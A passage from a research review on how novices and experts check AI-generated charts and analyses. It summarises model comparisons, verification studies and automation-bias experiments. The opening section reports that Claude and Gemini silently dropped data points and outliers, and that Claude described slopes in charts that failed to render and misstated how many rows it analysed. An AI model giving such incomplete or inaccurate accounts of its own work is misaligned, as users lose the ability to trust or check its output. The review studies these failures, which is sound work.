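### The same prompts on Gemini and Claude

Lee and colleagues gave the opening prompts of all 60 sessions to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to see whether other systems behave similarly. The same three coders judged the responses. ChatGPT's charts averaged 2.47 design flaws, Claude's 1.05 and Gemini's 0.72.

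The ChatGPT figure is the same as the June version's average for all charts, so the researchers may have carried over the old number. ChatGPT would still come last with the revised average. The averages count flaws per chart, but Gemini and Claude generally drew several charts per prompt, so a single response from either may have contained more flaws than its average suggests.

"Design flaws" here means missing chart elements and poor design, and the coders recorded problems with the analysis separately. A chart can therefore have few design flaws even if much of its data is missing. Claude frequently dropped data points without telling the user. It left out film genres with very few films, cars listed with zero horsepower and a year with only five entries. Some of these omissions are easy to defend, since a car listed with zero horsepower is almost certainly a gap in the data. But an investor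 comparing genres might be looking for the ones that few studios make. Some scatterplots of horsepower and fuel economy left out so many cars that the gaps were visible. Lee and colleagues suspect that Claude did this to emphasise regional trends.

Gemini also removed outliers from one chart without saying so. In another case, it explained why it used takings to represent market potential but not why it excluded certain genres. Such a partial explanation could be worse than none if it leads users to believe they have heard about every important choice. Lee and colleagues do not report how many charts had undisclosed omissions, so readers cannot tell which of the two systems made them more often.

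Claude made a different kind of error in several cases by interpreting charts that had failed to render. Beside one empty plot, it wrote that "the strong downward slope you see is the negative correlation" between power and fuel economy. The correlation may well be real, but the plot showed no slope. A novice can easily notice an empty chart, but would need more care to catch Claude's statement that it had analysed 719 films when the file had 709 rows.

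Lee and colleagues also write that neither Gemini nor Claude produced any unusable charts. This is hard to reconcile with the empty charts, unless the coders treated failed rendering as a separate problem.

The comparison covers only one response per prompt, without users or follow-up questions, and the same system can give different results each time. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated a request for the distribution of course ratings 100 times. Some runs added a box plot, and some histograms had odd gaps. But the histogram's scale never matched the reference chart, because the generated histograms cut off some values. A user who repeats the request might therefore notice the gaps but not the missing values.

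### Four levels of description

Text beside a chart could reveal an analysis choice, but it depends on what kind of text it is. The four levels that Lee and colleagues used to sort ChatGPT's commentary come from Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*. They developed the levels to improve chart descriptions for blind readers, and based them largely on 2,147 sentences that 120 online participants wrote about 50 charts. The film example could produce a sentence at each level:

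1. **Elements and encodings:** "The vertical axis shows the mean budget per film."
2. **Statistics and comparisons:** "The mean was 50 million in the first year and 40 million in the second."
3. **Trends and patterns:** "Budgets fell sharply."
4. **Context and explanation:** "Budgets fell because streaming services began to order cheaper films."

Lundgard and Satyanarayan call the first two levels perceiver-independent because software can generate such sentences from the chart's specification and data without anyone looking at the picture. The upper two depend on a perceiver. Two people can look at the same line and disagree about whether a 20% drop is "sharp." Checking an explanation, such as the one about streaming services, also requires knowledge from outside the dataset.

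Lee and colleagues take this to mean that viewers can verify the lower levels directly from the chart. That is mostly right, but it goes beyond the original definition, which is about how a sentence can be generated. A novice can check which bar is tallest, but can't easily read an average off a scatterplot. And if the system has dropped some rows, a statement about the tallest bar may match the chart but be wrong about the full data.

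Text at the higher levels also tends to omit the analysis choice. The sentence about the axis includes the word "mean", but "budgets fell sharply" does not. A system that had used totals could have written just as fluently that budgets soared. A description of the axes is therefore a natural place to learn about an aggregation, but the systems differed greatly in how often they gave one. The table shows how many times the coders recorded each kind of text in each system's 60 opening responses.

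| Text in the response | ChatGPT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements and encodings | 41 | 36 | 2 |
| Statistics and comparisons | 6 | 56 | 46 |
| Trends and patterns | 21 | 55 | 45 |
| Context and explanation | 18 | 21 | 26 |
| Reasons for analysis or design choices | 4 | 15 | 5 |

Gemini and Claude offered far more checkable facts than ChatGPT. But Claude almost never described what its charts showed before interpreting them, and the three systems did not often give reasons for their choices.

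### Later models and ambiguous requests

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested two models somewhat later or larger than those in this comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 747 ambiguous chart requests. Each request had about three possible meanings, which gave 2,251 conversations. In each conversation, a simulated user had one of those meanings in mind, answered the model's relevant questions and corrected its wrong assumptions.

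Both models usually drew a chart straight away instead of asking a clarifying question. They made an average of almost 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation, and only about one conversation in five had neither a wrong assumption nor a needless question. These results look worse than they are because the test gives every possible meaning of a request equal weight, including unlikely ones. A model that always answers a request with the same chart can therefore be right at most a third of the time (747 out of 2,251).

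In another respect, the test is easier than real use because the simulated user recognises every wrong assumption. A novice who receives a chart of totals may never realise that anything needs correcting. Dutta and colleagues counted wrong assumptions but not how often a model disclosed them, so their results show only how often users would need disclosure.

Having the model ask more questions helps only to some extent. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever a request was ambiguous, wrong assumptions fell from 1.16 to 0.73 per conversation, but irrelevant questions became more common. A typical one was whether to use a sum, an average or a count when the request already implied the answer. Even when such a question is relevant, a novice might not know how to answer it.

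Even a clear request does not guarantee a correct chart. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let models question a simulated user about tasks with an average of three ambiguities each. The best model scored 40 out of 100, and human participants scored about 80. In about 60% of GPT-5.2's errors, the model had established what the user wanted but failed to deliver it.

### Disclosure at the point of use

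Lee and colleagues propose that systems disclose important choices next to the part of the chart or text they affect. This would cover exclusions, transformations, aggregations, scales, encodings and chart type. The system would also indicate whether an interpretation follows directly from the displayed values, relies on perceptual judgment or draws on outside knowledge. In the film example, the axis could read "Mean budget per film", with the number of films under each year. The user could then see the aggregation without opening the data, and would only have to decide whether a mean answers the question. Checking would take less effort and be more likely to reveal an error.

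Even a simple chart involves decisions about rounding, date formats, missing values and colours, and a novice who has to read about all of them may overlook the one that matters. Lee and colleagues therefore propose showing only the choices that materially affect the chart or its interpretation, and letting users expand the rest.

This answer works if a few choices cause most of the harm and the system can identify them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) offers some support for the first condition. In that study, 150 Claude Code agents tested the same six hypotheses on ten years of stock-market data. Their estimates varied in much the same way as those of human teams, but a single choice of method could account for nearly all the variation. The agents worked autonomously and produced statistical estimates, not charts for novices, but the mean-versus-total case has the same structure.

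Identifying the important choices in advance is harder. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study by Bertran and colleagues that sorted AI analysts' decisions using a fixed list of categories. About a third of 1,120 items did not fit the list, and in one example a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. A fixed list of things to disclose could have similar gaps. For common choices, a system could instead try the alternatives. For example, it could compute the film trend with the mean, median and total, and flag the aggregation only if the trend's direction changes.

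Users may also read a disclosure without seeing why it matters. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a task in which an AI system looked for ways to increase sales but considered only values within the historical range, such as past levels of advertising. None of the business users noticed the problem, although it takes no technical skill to think of spending more on advertising than before. The researchers suggest that users may miss decisions buried in paragraphs or may struggle to imagine an alternative. The label "Mean budget per film" is easy to find, but it doesn't help users imagine an alternative. A short note that the total rose by 60% would do both. Lee and colleagues have not tested their proposal with users, so it is unknown how much such a note would help novices.

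A language model also cannot reliably disclose a choice that it did not detect. Nobody decided to leave out the café's cake sales, and the model could still label the bar "Total sales". Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026) argue in *Towards Actionable Visualization* that users should be able to trace a generated view back to its source data. For the café, the program that adds up the sales might only need to print, under each bar, how many rows it used and how many it left out.

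## How experienced people check AI-made analyses

A row count printed under each bar would give users something to check, but they would still need to know how to check it. People who work with data know more about this, and several studies show how they check AI-generated work. The participants were professional analysts, chart designers, scientists and graduates with a lot of charting experience, and most of them checked tables, images or written claims, not charts. These studies are therefore poor evidence of how often novices catch errors, but they show which checks work and what a person has to know to make them.

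### Ten prepared answers, eight of them wrong

For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) observed 22 employees of a large software company who analysed data as part of their jobs. Their experience ranged from six months to 26 years. Half mainly used spreadsheets, and one had never written code.

The researchers wanted realistic mistakes, so they gave GPT-4 660 questions that data scientists had written about public datasets. They took 50 of the more complex questions that it got wrong and gave them to Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature that writes and runs Python code on a file the user uploads. Code Interpreter failed on 22 of the 50. From this material they built ten tasks, eight with a wrong answer and two with a correct one. The models date from 2023, and newer systems would probably answer many of these questions correctly.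 The study still shows what people do when an answer is wrong.

Analysts saw the AI's explanation and commented code in the main panel of the screen, with the original data, the table from each major step, the final result and small summary charts beside it. They could sort and filter the tables but could not ask the AI anything further. Each task came with a written description of the analysis's goal, and the researchers answered questions about the data. A practice task contained an error to alert analysts to possible mistakes. A café owner using a chat window has far less help and usually no reason to expect a mistake.

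### Five units or two products

Gu and colleagues use one of the tasks as their introductory example. In it, three fictional analysts at an online seller want to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. One asks an AI system, "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?" The system answers 5, but the correct answer is 2.

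The example doesn't list the orders, but a few invented ones from November can produce both numbers:

| Order | Product | Units | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp | 3 | Returned |
| 2 | Kettle | 2 | Returned |
| 3 | Lamp | 1 | Delivered |

Adding up the units in the returned orders gives 5, and counting the different products gives 2. Counting the returned orders also gives 2, but only because each product appears in a single returned order. If the customer in the third order had returned the lamp too, there would be 6 units, 3 returned orders and still 2 products.

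The fictional analyst reads the AI's explanation, skims the code and accepts its answer of 5. The mistake is found only because two colleagues did the same analysis themselves, one in a spreadsheet and one in Python, and both got 2. Their work has a flaw too, because as printed both filter for delivered orders, presumably a slip for returned ones.

The AI's arithmetic is correct, and a warehouse manager might well want to know the number of units. The error, as with the mean and total film budgets, is that the calculation doesn't answer the question asked. It would be just as hard to see in a bar chart labeled "Items returned" as it is in the single number. Of the four real analysts who worked on this task, two noticed a problem.

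### Procedure first or data first

Gu and colleagues divided the sessions into 52 checking episodes, each covering one analyst's work on one task. They distinguish two kinds of check. In a procedure-oriented check, the analyst reads the explanation and code, mainly to find out what the AI did. In a data-oriented check, the analyst looks at the tables, mainly to see whether the data make sense.

Analysts began with the procedure in 41 of the 52 episodes, and in 35 of those they used the tables to help follow it. One analyst with no Python experience worked out how to answer the question in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared those steps with the AI's. Another tried to reproduce the AI's steps by filtering the tables and found that the results did not match. The layout may have encouraged people to start with the procedure, since the explanation filled the main panel.

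In the other 11 episodes, the analysts began with the data. In a task about television frequencies, for example, one analyst explored the original table and found faulty entries in the frequency column before looking at the AI's method.

In 34 episodes, the analyst noticed something that might make the AI's answer wrong, and in half of these the analyst then turned to the data. In one task, the AI had to list the best-rated Nivea products. An analyst read the AI's procedure and realised that the AI had not considered the separate brand name "Nivea Men", then filtered the original table to check individual products.

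Several analysts liked the summary charts, but one found them useless because it was unclear how the software had summarised the data. Someone who uses a chart to check an analysis has to know how that chart aggregates the data.

### The errors that analysts missed

Of the 52 episodes, 39 involved a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues do not report in how many of these the analyst correctly rejected the answer. The appendix lists the steps in every episode, but it uses the same final label for confirming an error and for ruling one out. It does show that the analyst noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 episodes. Analysts therefore missed the error in at least the other 11 (28%), and possibly in more, since the problem they noticed may not have been the real one.

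The analysts also raised false alarms in six of the 13 episodes with a correct answer. One became suspicious because the number of rows in a table differed from a quick mental estimate. An analyst who notices something odd therefore still has to find out whether it matters.

Some errors were much easier to notice than others, as a count by task shows:

| What the AI did wrong | Episodes in which the analyst noticed a problem |
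|---|---|
| Left "Nivea Men" out of a list of Nivea products | 4 of 4 |
| Overlooked valid television frequencies in other columns | 4 of 4 |
| Read a marker column called "2021" as a hotel's rank in 2021 | 5 of 6 |
| Kept films with faulty budgets in a ranking of returns | 4 of 5 |
| Filtered flights in the wrong order and counted bookings as flights | 4 of 5 |
| Used the lowest fare where the goal called for the lowest average fare | 3 of 6 |
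| Counted units where the goal called for products | 2 of 4 |
| Calculated percentages in the wrong direction | 2 of 5 |

In the first four tasks, the AI mishandled particular rows, columns or values, and analysts noticed a problem in 17 of 19 episodes. In the last four, it mainly chose the wrong calculation, and they noticed a problem in 11 of 20. With so few episodes, the gap is only suggestive, but it makes sense. An analyst can point to a missing brand in the table, but a fare can still look plausible when the AI has calculated the minimum instead of the average.

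The percentage task may exaggerate the gap. Gu and colleagues count the AI's answer as wrong because its percentages add up to 100 within each genre instead of within each language. But the prompt, read literally, asks for percentages within each genre. Analysts could see the mismatch only by comparing the answer with the separate description of the goal. One analyst planned to check whether the percentages in a column added up to 100, a sensible test that helps only if the analyst knows whether the columns or the rows should add up to 100.

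Neither starting point was clearly better. Analysts who began with the procedure noticed a problem in 24 of 31 episodes with a wrong answer, and those who began with the data noticed one in 4 of 8. Eight episodes are too few for a comparison, and the analysts chose their own approach.

Having the AI state its assumptions did seem to help. In the hotel task, its explanation included the word "assuming" next to its reading of the 2021 column, and Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster in tasks like this. This modestly supports Lee and colleagues' proposal that systems disclose their analysis choices, though the evidence comes from analysts looking for mistakes rather than novices who expect a finished chart.

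### Checking the AI against its own plan

Two of the analysts who accepted a wrong answer had checked it quite carefully. On the returned-orders task, a program manager with ten years' experience reviewed the original data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect, and found that the result matched. But the match showed only that the AI had correctly carried out its plan to add up units, which gives 5.

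The other analyst was a software engineer with 15 years' experience, who worked on the task in which the AI counted bookings as flights. The engineer was sceptical at first, but explored the tables alongside the explanation and code and decided that the result "looked more or less correct". A colleague on the same task thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and investigated. This expectation came from general knowledge about flights, so it could conflict with the AI's answer.

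These cases are more likely to be examples of automation bias than most of the novices' mistakes with ChatGPT, because both analysts had the goal and the data in front of them and probably had the skill to see the conflict. Still, an analyst who had misread the goal would have behaved the same way.

An experiment on a different task suggests that explanations can make people miss errors, which two cases cannot show. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the American public, not analysts, to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of these answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

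People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for those with the article and 64.7% for those with the paragraphs. Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 80.8%, 85.7% and 83.1%, which conceals a large difference in how many errors they caught. If *a* is the share of correct answers that people accept and *d* the share of wrong answers that they catch, then

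acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.3(2*d* − 1). With the reported averages, *d* is about 0.74 for people with the article, 0.81 for those with the paragraphs and only 0.40 for those with the explanation. The explanation group did well overall because they accepted nearly all the correct answers.

This *d* plays the same role as the *d* in the cost model. The explanation cut the average time for a correct judgment from 46 seconds with the full article to 25, but it also nearly halved the chance of catching an error. The effect may be smaller for analysts, who can compare an explanation with the data. Irons and colleagues did not let the explanation group open the article, and they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

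### What chart designers report doing

The analysts in these tasks had to decide whether an answer was right. At work, people choose for themselves how much to check. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 visualization practitioners from eight countries, whom they recruited through a professional community called the Data Visualization Society. The interviews took place in September and October 2025 and covered the practitioners' own charts and data. These are the checks they mentioned:

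| Check | Practitioners, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot checks of a few values | 5 |
| Comparing summary statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 |
| Running the code | 4 |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another model to check or run tests | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |
| Consulting trusted outside sources | 2 |
| Asking for several types of chart for the same task | 2 |
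| Searching online | 1 |
| Asking the model for an explanation | 1 |

The most common check is also one of the easiest, but it finds only visible errors. One practitioner described code that runs without trouble but groups the data incorrectly or uses an unsuitable default, producing results that look fine at first. Looking at the chart or confirming that the code runs would not reveal these mistakes. Comparing the chart with the raw data might, but only three people mentioned doing so.

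These numbers show what came up in conversations that averaged 28 minutes, so some practitioners may use checks they did not mention. The interviews also depend on people describing their own habits accurately. Small differences between the rows mean little.

Spot checks can be more effective than they seem, depending on the error. If a share *q* of the values on a chart is wrong and someone checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong value is roughly

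*d* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

When one value in ten is wrong, five spot checks find an error about 41% of the time. A wrong aggregation usually affects every bar, so checking one may be enough if the person knows how the bar should have been calculated. To find missing rows, the person has to pick rows from the file and look for them on the chart. If a scatterplot leaves out some cars, for example, checking the plotted points won't reveal the gap, because every one of them may be correct.

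Most of the practitioners were wary of AI output. One said to "never trust LLM output", and ten of the 18 shared AI results only after changing or verifying them. But not all of these experienced chart makers could read code, since some worked in tools such as Excel and Tableau and did not program. Spivak and colleagues also note that chart-making systems often do not show the code by default.

Experienced practitioners could also make a chart themselves when the model failed to repair it. One asked a model to shade certain American states on a map. The model missed one, and on the next attempt it added that state along with the whole Eastern seaboard. After several more failures, the practitioner made the map by hand. In the cost model, this option limits the damage from a low repair rate *r*, but novices who cannot make the chart themselves don't have it.

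### Scientists checking their own data

Watching experienced people work gives a better idea of how often they check than interviewing them does. For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists who study the arrangement of cells in tissue. Each worked on their own images for about an hour with Claude Science, Anthropic's system for scientific analysis. The sessions used Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, far newer models than those behind the returned-orders task. The participants were experts in the subject, but two gave their comfort with coding the lowest possible rating.

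All ten biologists inspected images to judge the system's work. The researchers rated how closely participants inspected a result at 209 moments, and participants carried on without looking at an available result in only eight of them. The novices who used ChatGPT made three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since a glance at an image counts as inspection, but the difference in attitude is clear. The biologists also had expertise and a stake in the outcome, which the novices lacked.

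The scientists spent much of their effort getting something they could check. They wanted to zoom into the tissue and switch individual markers on and off, but none of the system's 75 visualizations was interactive. Four scientists opened the data in a separate image viewer. One of them had first asked the system for an interactive view, and got a working one only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Eight scientists had trouble following what the system was doing. In the cost model, all of this adds to *c* before the person has judged anything.

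Hugie and colleagues had no correct answers to compare against, so their study shows that the scientists checked but not how often they were right. For some steps, there may be no better test than checking by eye. When software outlined the cells in an image, for example, the scientists could only look at whether the outlines followed the visible cells.

### Fact-checking with AI and charts

In an August 2026 study, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues asked 22 people to check the claims in an article about the film industry against a dataset of 1,724 films, using whatever tools they liked. The participants were university graduates aged 18 to 34, who rated their experience with visualization at 5.68 out of 7 on average. The researchers had planted six claims in the article: three that the data supported, two that were misleading and one that the data could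 not settle.

Participants used a browser extension with four tools. Auto Check ran code on the data and returned a verdict with a chart and its reasoning. AI Chat answered questions. Table Explorer let people sort and filter the films, and Chart Builder let them make a chart by choosing columns, a chart type and an aggregation. Both AI tools ran on GPT-4.1, an older model.

People used Chart Builder most, on 105 of the 156 claims they investigated. They used AI Chat on 91, Auto Check on 90 and Table Explorer on 45. Nine participants tended to start with an AI tool and confirm the result by hand, six started by hand and used AI as a supplement, and four used both in parallel. The researchers placed one person in two of these groups and four in none. Many people changed their approach from claim to claim. One participant stopped using Auto Check after it gave a wrong verdict.

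In 55 cases, participants opened Chart Builder after Auto Check had finished, to see whether their own chart supported its conclusion. Ten participants often based their verdict on such a chart. Ten, including some of the same people, wanted several tools to agree before they reached a verdict. A few participants checked one AI tool against the other. One of them got two different correlations for the same relationship and could not tell which to believe without going back to the data.

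For 79 verdicts on the planted claims, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues could compare their own label with those of Auto Check and the participants:

| Researchers' label | Auto Check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 56 of 79 (71%) | 60 of 79 (76%) |

The totals are less impressive than they look, because marking every claim as verified would have scored 57%. Even with the data and four tools, participants judged misleading or unverifiable claims correctly only 18 times out of 34.

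Most of the mistakes involved one claim. The article correctly stated that dramas had the highest average rating, but concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Charting the average rating by genre confirms the ranking but not the conclusion. Seeing the error requires reasoning about what ratings can show, which more charts of the same averages won't provide. Participants gave their "verified" verdicts an average confidence of 6.6 out of 7, and these verdicts accounted for most of their mistakes on the misleading claims.

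The similar pattern of mistakes suggests that Auto Check may have led people into some of these errors. But Nguyen-Truong and colleagues do not report how often Auto Check and the participant were wrong about the same claim, or what participants believed before they saw its verdict. Without this information, we can't tell automation bias from a weakness in reasoning that participants and Auto Check share.

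In the study, participants with lower data literacy were more willing to leave the work to the AI. One, who called charting "too much of a mental task", relied more on AI tools despite trusting them less. People who find it hard to make a chart may therefore be the least able to check one by this method.

### Which checks a novice could make

Programming skill matters less than one might expect. The analyst who had never written code noticed a problem in the hotel task by working from the tables, and others followed unfamiliar Python code because they recognised the operations from SQL. Gu and colleagues conclude that people who check AI analyses need to understand common data operations, such as filtering, sorting, merging tables, and aggregating with a sum, average or count.

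Some useful checks need no such knowledge. A novice can reread the request and see whether the chart covers everything in it. Judging whether the values are plausible is harder with unfamiliar data, but someone who knows the subject can do it, as the analyst did with the 2,800 flights. Another analyst noticed *Jurassic World* in a ranking of Bollywood films, an error that anyone who knows the film could have caught. A café owner who bakes every morning would probably notice if the bar for cakes was half its usual height, but might well miss a shortfall of 5%.

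A novice can spot-check a chart when each mark stands for a single row. In a scatterplot of cars, the user can pick a car from the file, find its horsepower and fuel economy, and look for the matching point. Checking a bar that combines several hundred sales requires filtering the right rows and aggregating them correctly. A novice can learn to do this in a spreadsheet, but has to know that it is necessary.

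Other checks are easy but prove less than a novice may think. Rerunning the code shows that it works, but it doesn't show that the code answers the question. Asking the AI for an explanation can expose a misunderstanding, but it can also lead the user to judge the answer by the AI's own plan. A second AI system may give a different answer, which is a good reason for doubt, but the novice then has to decide between the two answers.

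Building a second chart requires the most knowledge of data operations. To check a chart of returned items, the user has to decide whether to add up units, count orders or count different products. A novice who adds up units will get 5 again and take it as confirmation. Interfaces that split an analysis into steps can show where the 5 came from, but the user still has to recognise that it is the wrong quantity.

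A quick precaution is to write down what one wants to count, and a rough guess at the answer, before looking at the AI's output. A note such as "different products, probably two or three" would have made 5 look suspicious. Some of the more experienced analysts already form expectations this way. Gu and colleagues recommend the habit but did not test whether it helps novices.

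## Experiments on accepting and correcting AI output

People who can find an error may still let it pass, perhaps because correcting it takes extra work or because they think well of AI. It is hard to tell these reasons apart by watching people work, but experiments can vary one condition at a time. Two experiments did so with material close to AI-made charts. In one, general online workers checked figures from tables. In the other, people with some experience of data analysis chose between two sets of charts. Neither experiment recruited visualization novices.

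### Checking an AI's figures against a table

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and one value "according to the AI", which participants could accept or flag as wrong. The rules for a correct value were at the bottom of the screen. For example, it had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage.

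The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could control which ones were wrong. They based the errors on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of table.

After a short tutorial, everyone checked the same ten tables. The researchers varied three conditions independently, producing eight groups. Half the participants only had to flag a wrong value, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

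Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of the suggestions for these tables were wrong and three were right. Participants judged about two thirds of the suggestions correctly, only moderately better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting everything.

Beck and colleagues report that participants' success in catching errors depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of those in which the suggestion came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% when they had to apply one of the rules to see the error. They did even worse on a correct suggestion that required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity, which only 21% accepted.

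Guessing would have produced about 50% in both cases, so something about these tables probably made the wrong answer look right. For instance, a figure can match the table exactly but cover only part of the company. The professional analysts who checked AI-made analyses had a similar weakness, noticing mishandled rows and values more often than wrong calculations. But each kind of error appeared in only one or two tables here, so the particular tables may explain some of the difference.

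### The effect of having to correct an error

Participants who had to type in the right value flagged fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes an earlier manuscript of the study, gives the full regression results. The table below converts them into percentages for the model's baseline group, Asian American women under 35 who worked quickly, averaged over the bonus and the early suggestions. Other groups start from different percentages, but the model assumes the same proportional change in the odds for all groups.

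| Participants | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of AI, only had to flag errors | 30% | 39% |
| Sceptical of AI, also had to type the right value | 35% | 31% |
| Favourable to AI, only had to flag errors | 38% | 36% |

Having to type the value raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 24% on average. Among participants who saw correct suggestions at the start, the increase was about 44% with a bonus and about 11% without one, and the 11% increase was not statistically significant.

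People plausibly rejected fewer correct values because those who had to supply a better number looked for one and withdrew their objection when they couldn't find it. Requiring a correction can therefore improve some judgments while discouraging people from reporting real errors.

Typing a number is a different cost from checking, because people pay it only after they decide that something is wrong. If *k* is the cost of correcting an error, the earlier condition for when checking pays becomes

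*p* × *d* × (*r* × *L* − *k*) > *c*

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an error, a user who checks has an 80% chance of spotting it, and repairs always work. If missing the error would mean a loss of 500, a correction burden of 20 in the same units barely matters because it lowers the value of a check from 40 to 38.4. If the loss would be only 25, the same burden lowers the value from 2 to 0.4. Paid online workers are close to the second case because they lose almost nothing by missing an error. A café owner applying for a loan has more at stake, but repairing a chart can take several prompts and still fail, which is a far larger burden than typing one number.

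The experiment cannot show whether the participants who had to type values stopped looking for errors or noticed them but did not report them. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags. A chart tool could similarly let users report that a bar looks wrong without having to give the correct value.

### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes to AI

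The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. In Beck's model, its estimated effect was less than half a percentage point among participants who only had to flag errors and began with correct suggestions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier studies could stem from a lack of incentive to review AI advice properly. This experiment does not support that idea, but it is a weak test because only one participant in ten could win the bonus, making it worth an average of 7.5 pence per person. Larger payments did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, where errors were easy to recognise, but they are less likely to help people who do not know what an error looks like.

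The first three suggestions also had little effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence on automation bias, but also cites research in which early interactions with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. The two findings may be compatible. Participants could learn that the early suggestions were wrong only by noticing the errors, so those who missed them had no reason to become more suspicious.

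Attitudes to AI were more clearly associated with performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six survey questions about AI and automation. The half with more favourable attitudes had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong suggestion than the more sceptical half. The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half.

In the dissertation's model, differences by working time and between some ethnic groups were larger than differences by attitude, although Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. The later version of the study groups participants' attitudes more finely, which may affect this ranking. The three slower quarters of participants had 42% to 48% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion than the fastest quarter. Age also mattered somewhat,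 as participants aged 35 to 54 missed fewer errors than those under 35.

The researchers did not manipulate any of these characteristics, so the associations may not be causal. People who are careful by habit, for example, might be both warier of AI and better at checking.

The advantage of scepticism also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the table above, the sceptics accepted 8 percentage points fewer wrong suggestions but rejected 3 points more correct ones. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, they come out ahead only when

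8*p* > 3(1 − *p*)

which means that more than about 27% of suggestions have to be wrong. In the experiment, the share was 57%. If a system made an error in one chart out of ten and these rates stayed the same, the sceptics would make slightly more mistakes overall. They might still be better off, since missing an error usually does more harm than rechecking a correct chart.

### From a table to a chart

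The participants had several advantages that someone with an AI-made chart usually lacks. They were asked whether one number at a time was correct, with the source table and the rules on the same screen. A bar in a chart may combine hundreds of rows from a file the user has not opened. The user wants a finished chart, and nobody asks them whether each bar is right. A novice's chance of spotting a wrong total is therefore likely to be well below the participants' 77% detection rate for values from the wrong cell. Their 31% rate for errors that required a rule is probably a closer comparison, since choosing between a mean and a total also requires understanding what the number should represent.

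The finding about effort should transfer better because it concerns what people do once they suspect an error. The size of the effect for charts is unknown.

The study also does not establish how much of the overreliance was automation bias. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, though they acknowledge that one would have been valuable. Some participants who accepted a wrong figure might have made the same mistake without a suggestion. Every participant was also told that the suggestions came from an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have trusted a human colleague less.

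### The same charts under two labels

In an older experiment, *Vis Ex Machina*, Zehrung, Correll and colleagues (2021) did vary the supposed source. Their 114 online participants, most aged 18 to 24, had at least taken a data science course, worked in analytics or had similar experience. Participants imagined they were preparing to pitch a film to a studio and wanted data on what makes films successful.

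Participants first ranked the five kinds of data they most wanted to see, such as budgets or genres. They then saw two panels of six charts each, one labelled "Human-Curated" and the other "Algorithmically-Generated". The researchers had made all the charts and assigned the labels at random. They also varied how relevant each panel was overall, based on the kinds of data that people in a pilot study had most wanted to see. Participants rated both panels and chose one to work with.

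Before seeing the charts, 60% said that they preferred recommendations from humans, 15% preferred algorithms and 25% had no preference. Their choices were almost evenly split between the two labels:

| Stated preference | Share of participants | Chose the panel labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 58% |
| Algorithm | 15% | 41% |
| None | 25% | 38% |
| All | 100% | about 50% |

Zehrung and colleagues conclude that participants were largely indifferent to the source. That holds for the group as a whole, but opposite leanings that cancel out can also produce an even split. Participants who had said they preferred humans chose the human panel 58% of the time, compared with about 39% of everyone else. With 114 people making one choice each, this gap is only suggestive. Any link is also surprising, because the preference question was about song recommendations, not charts.

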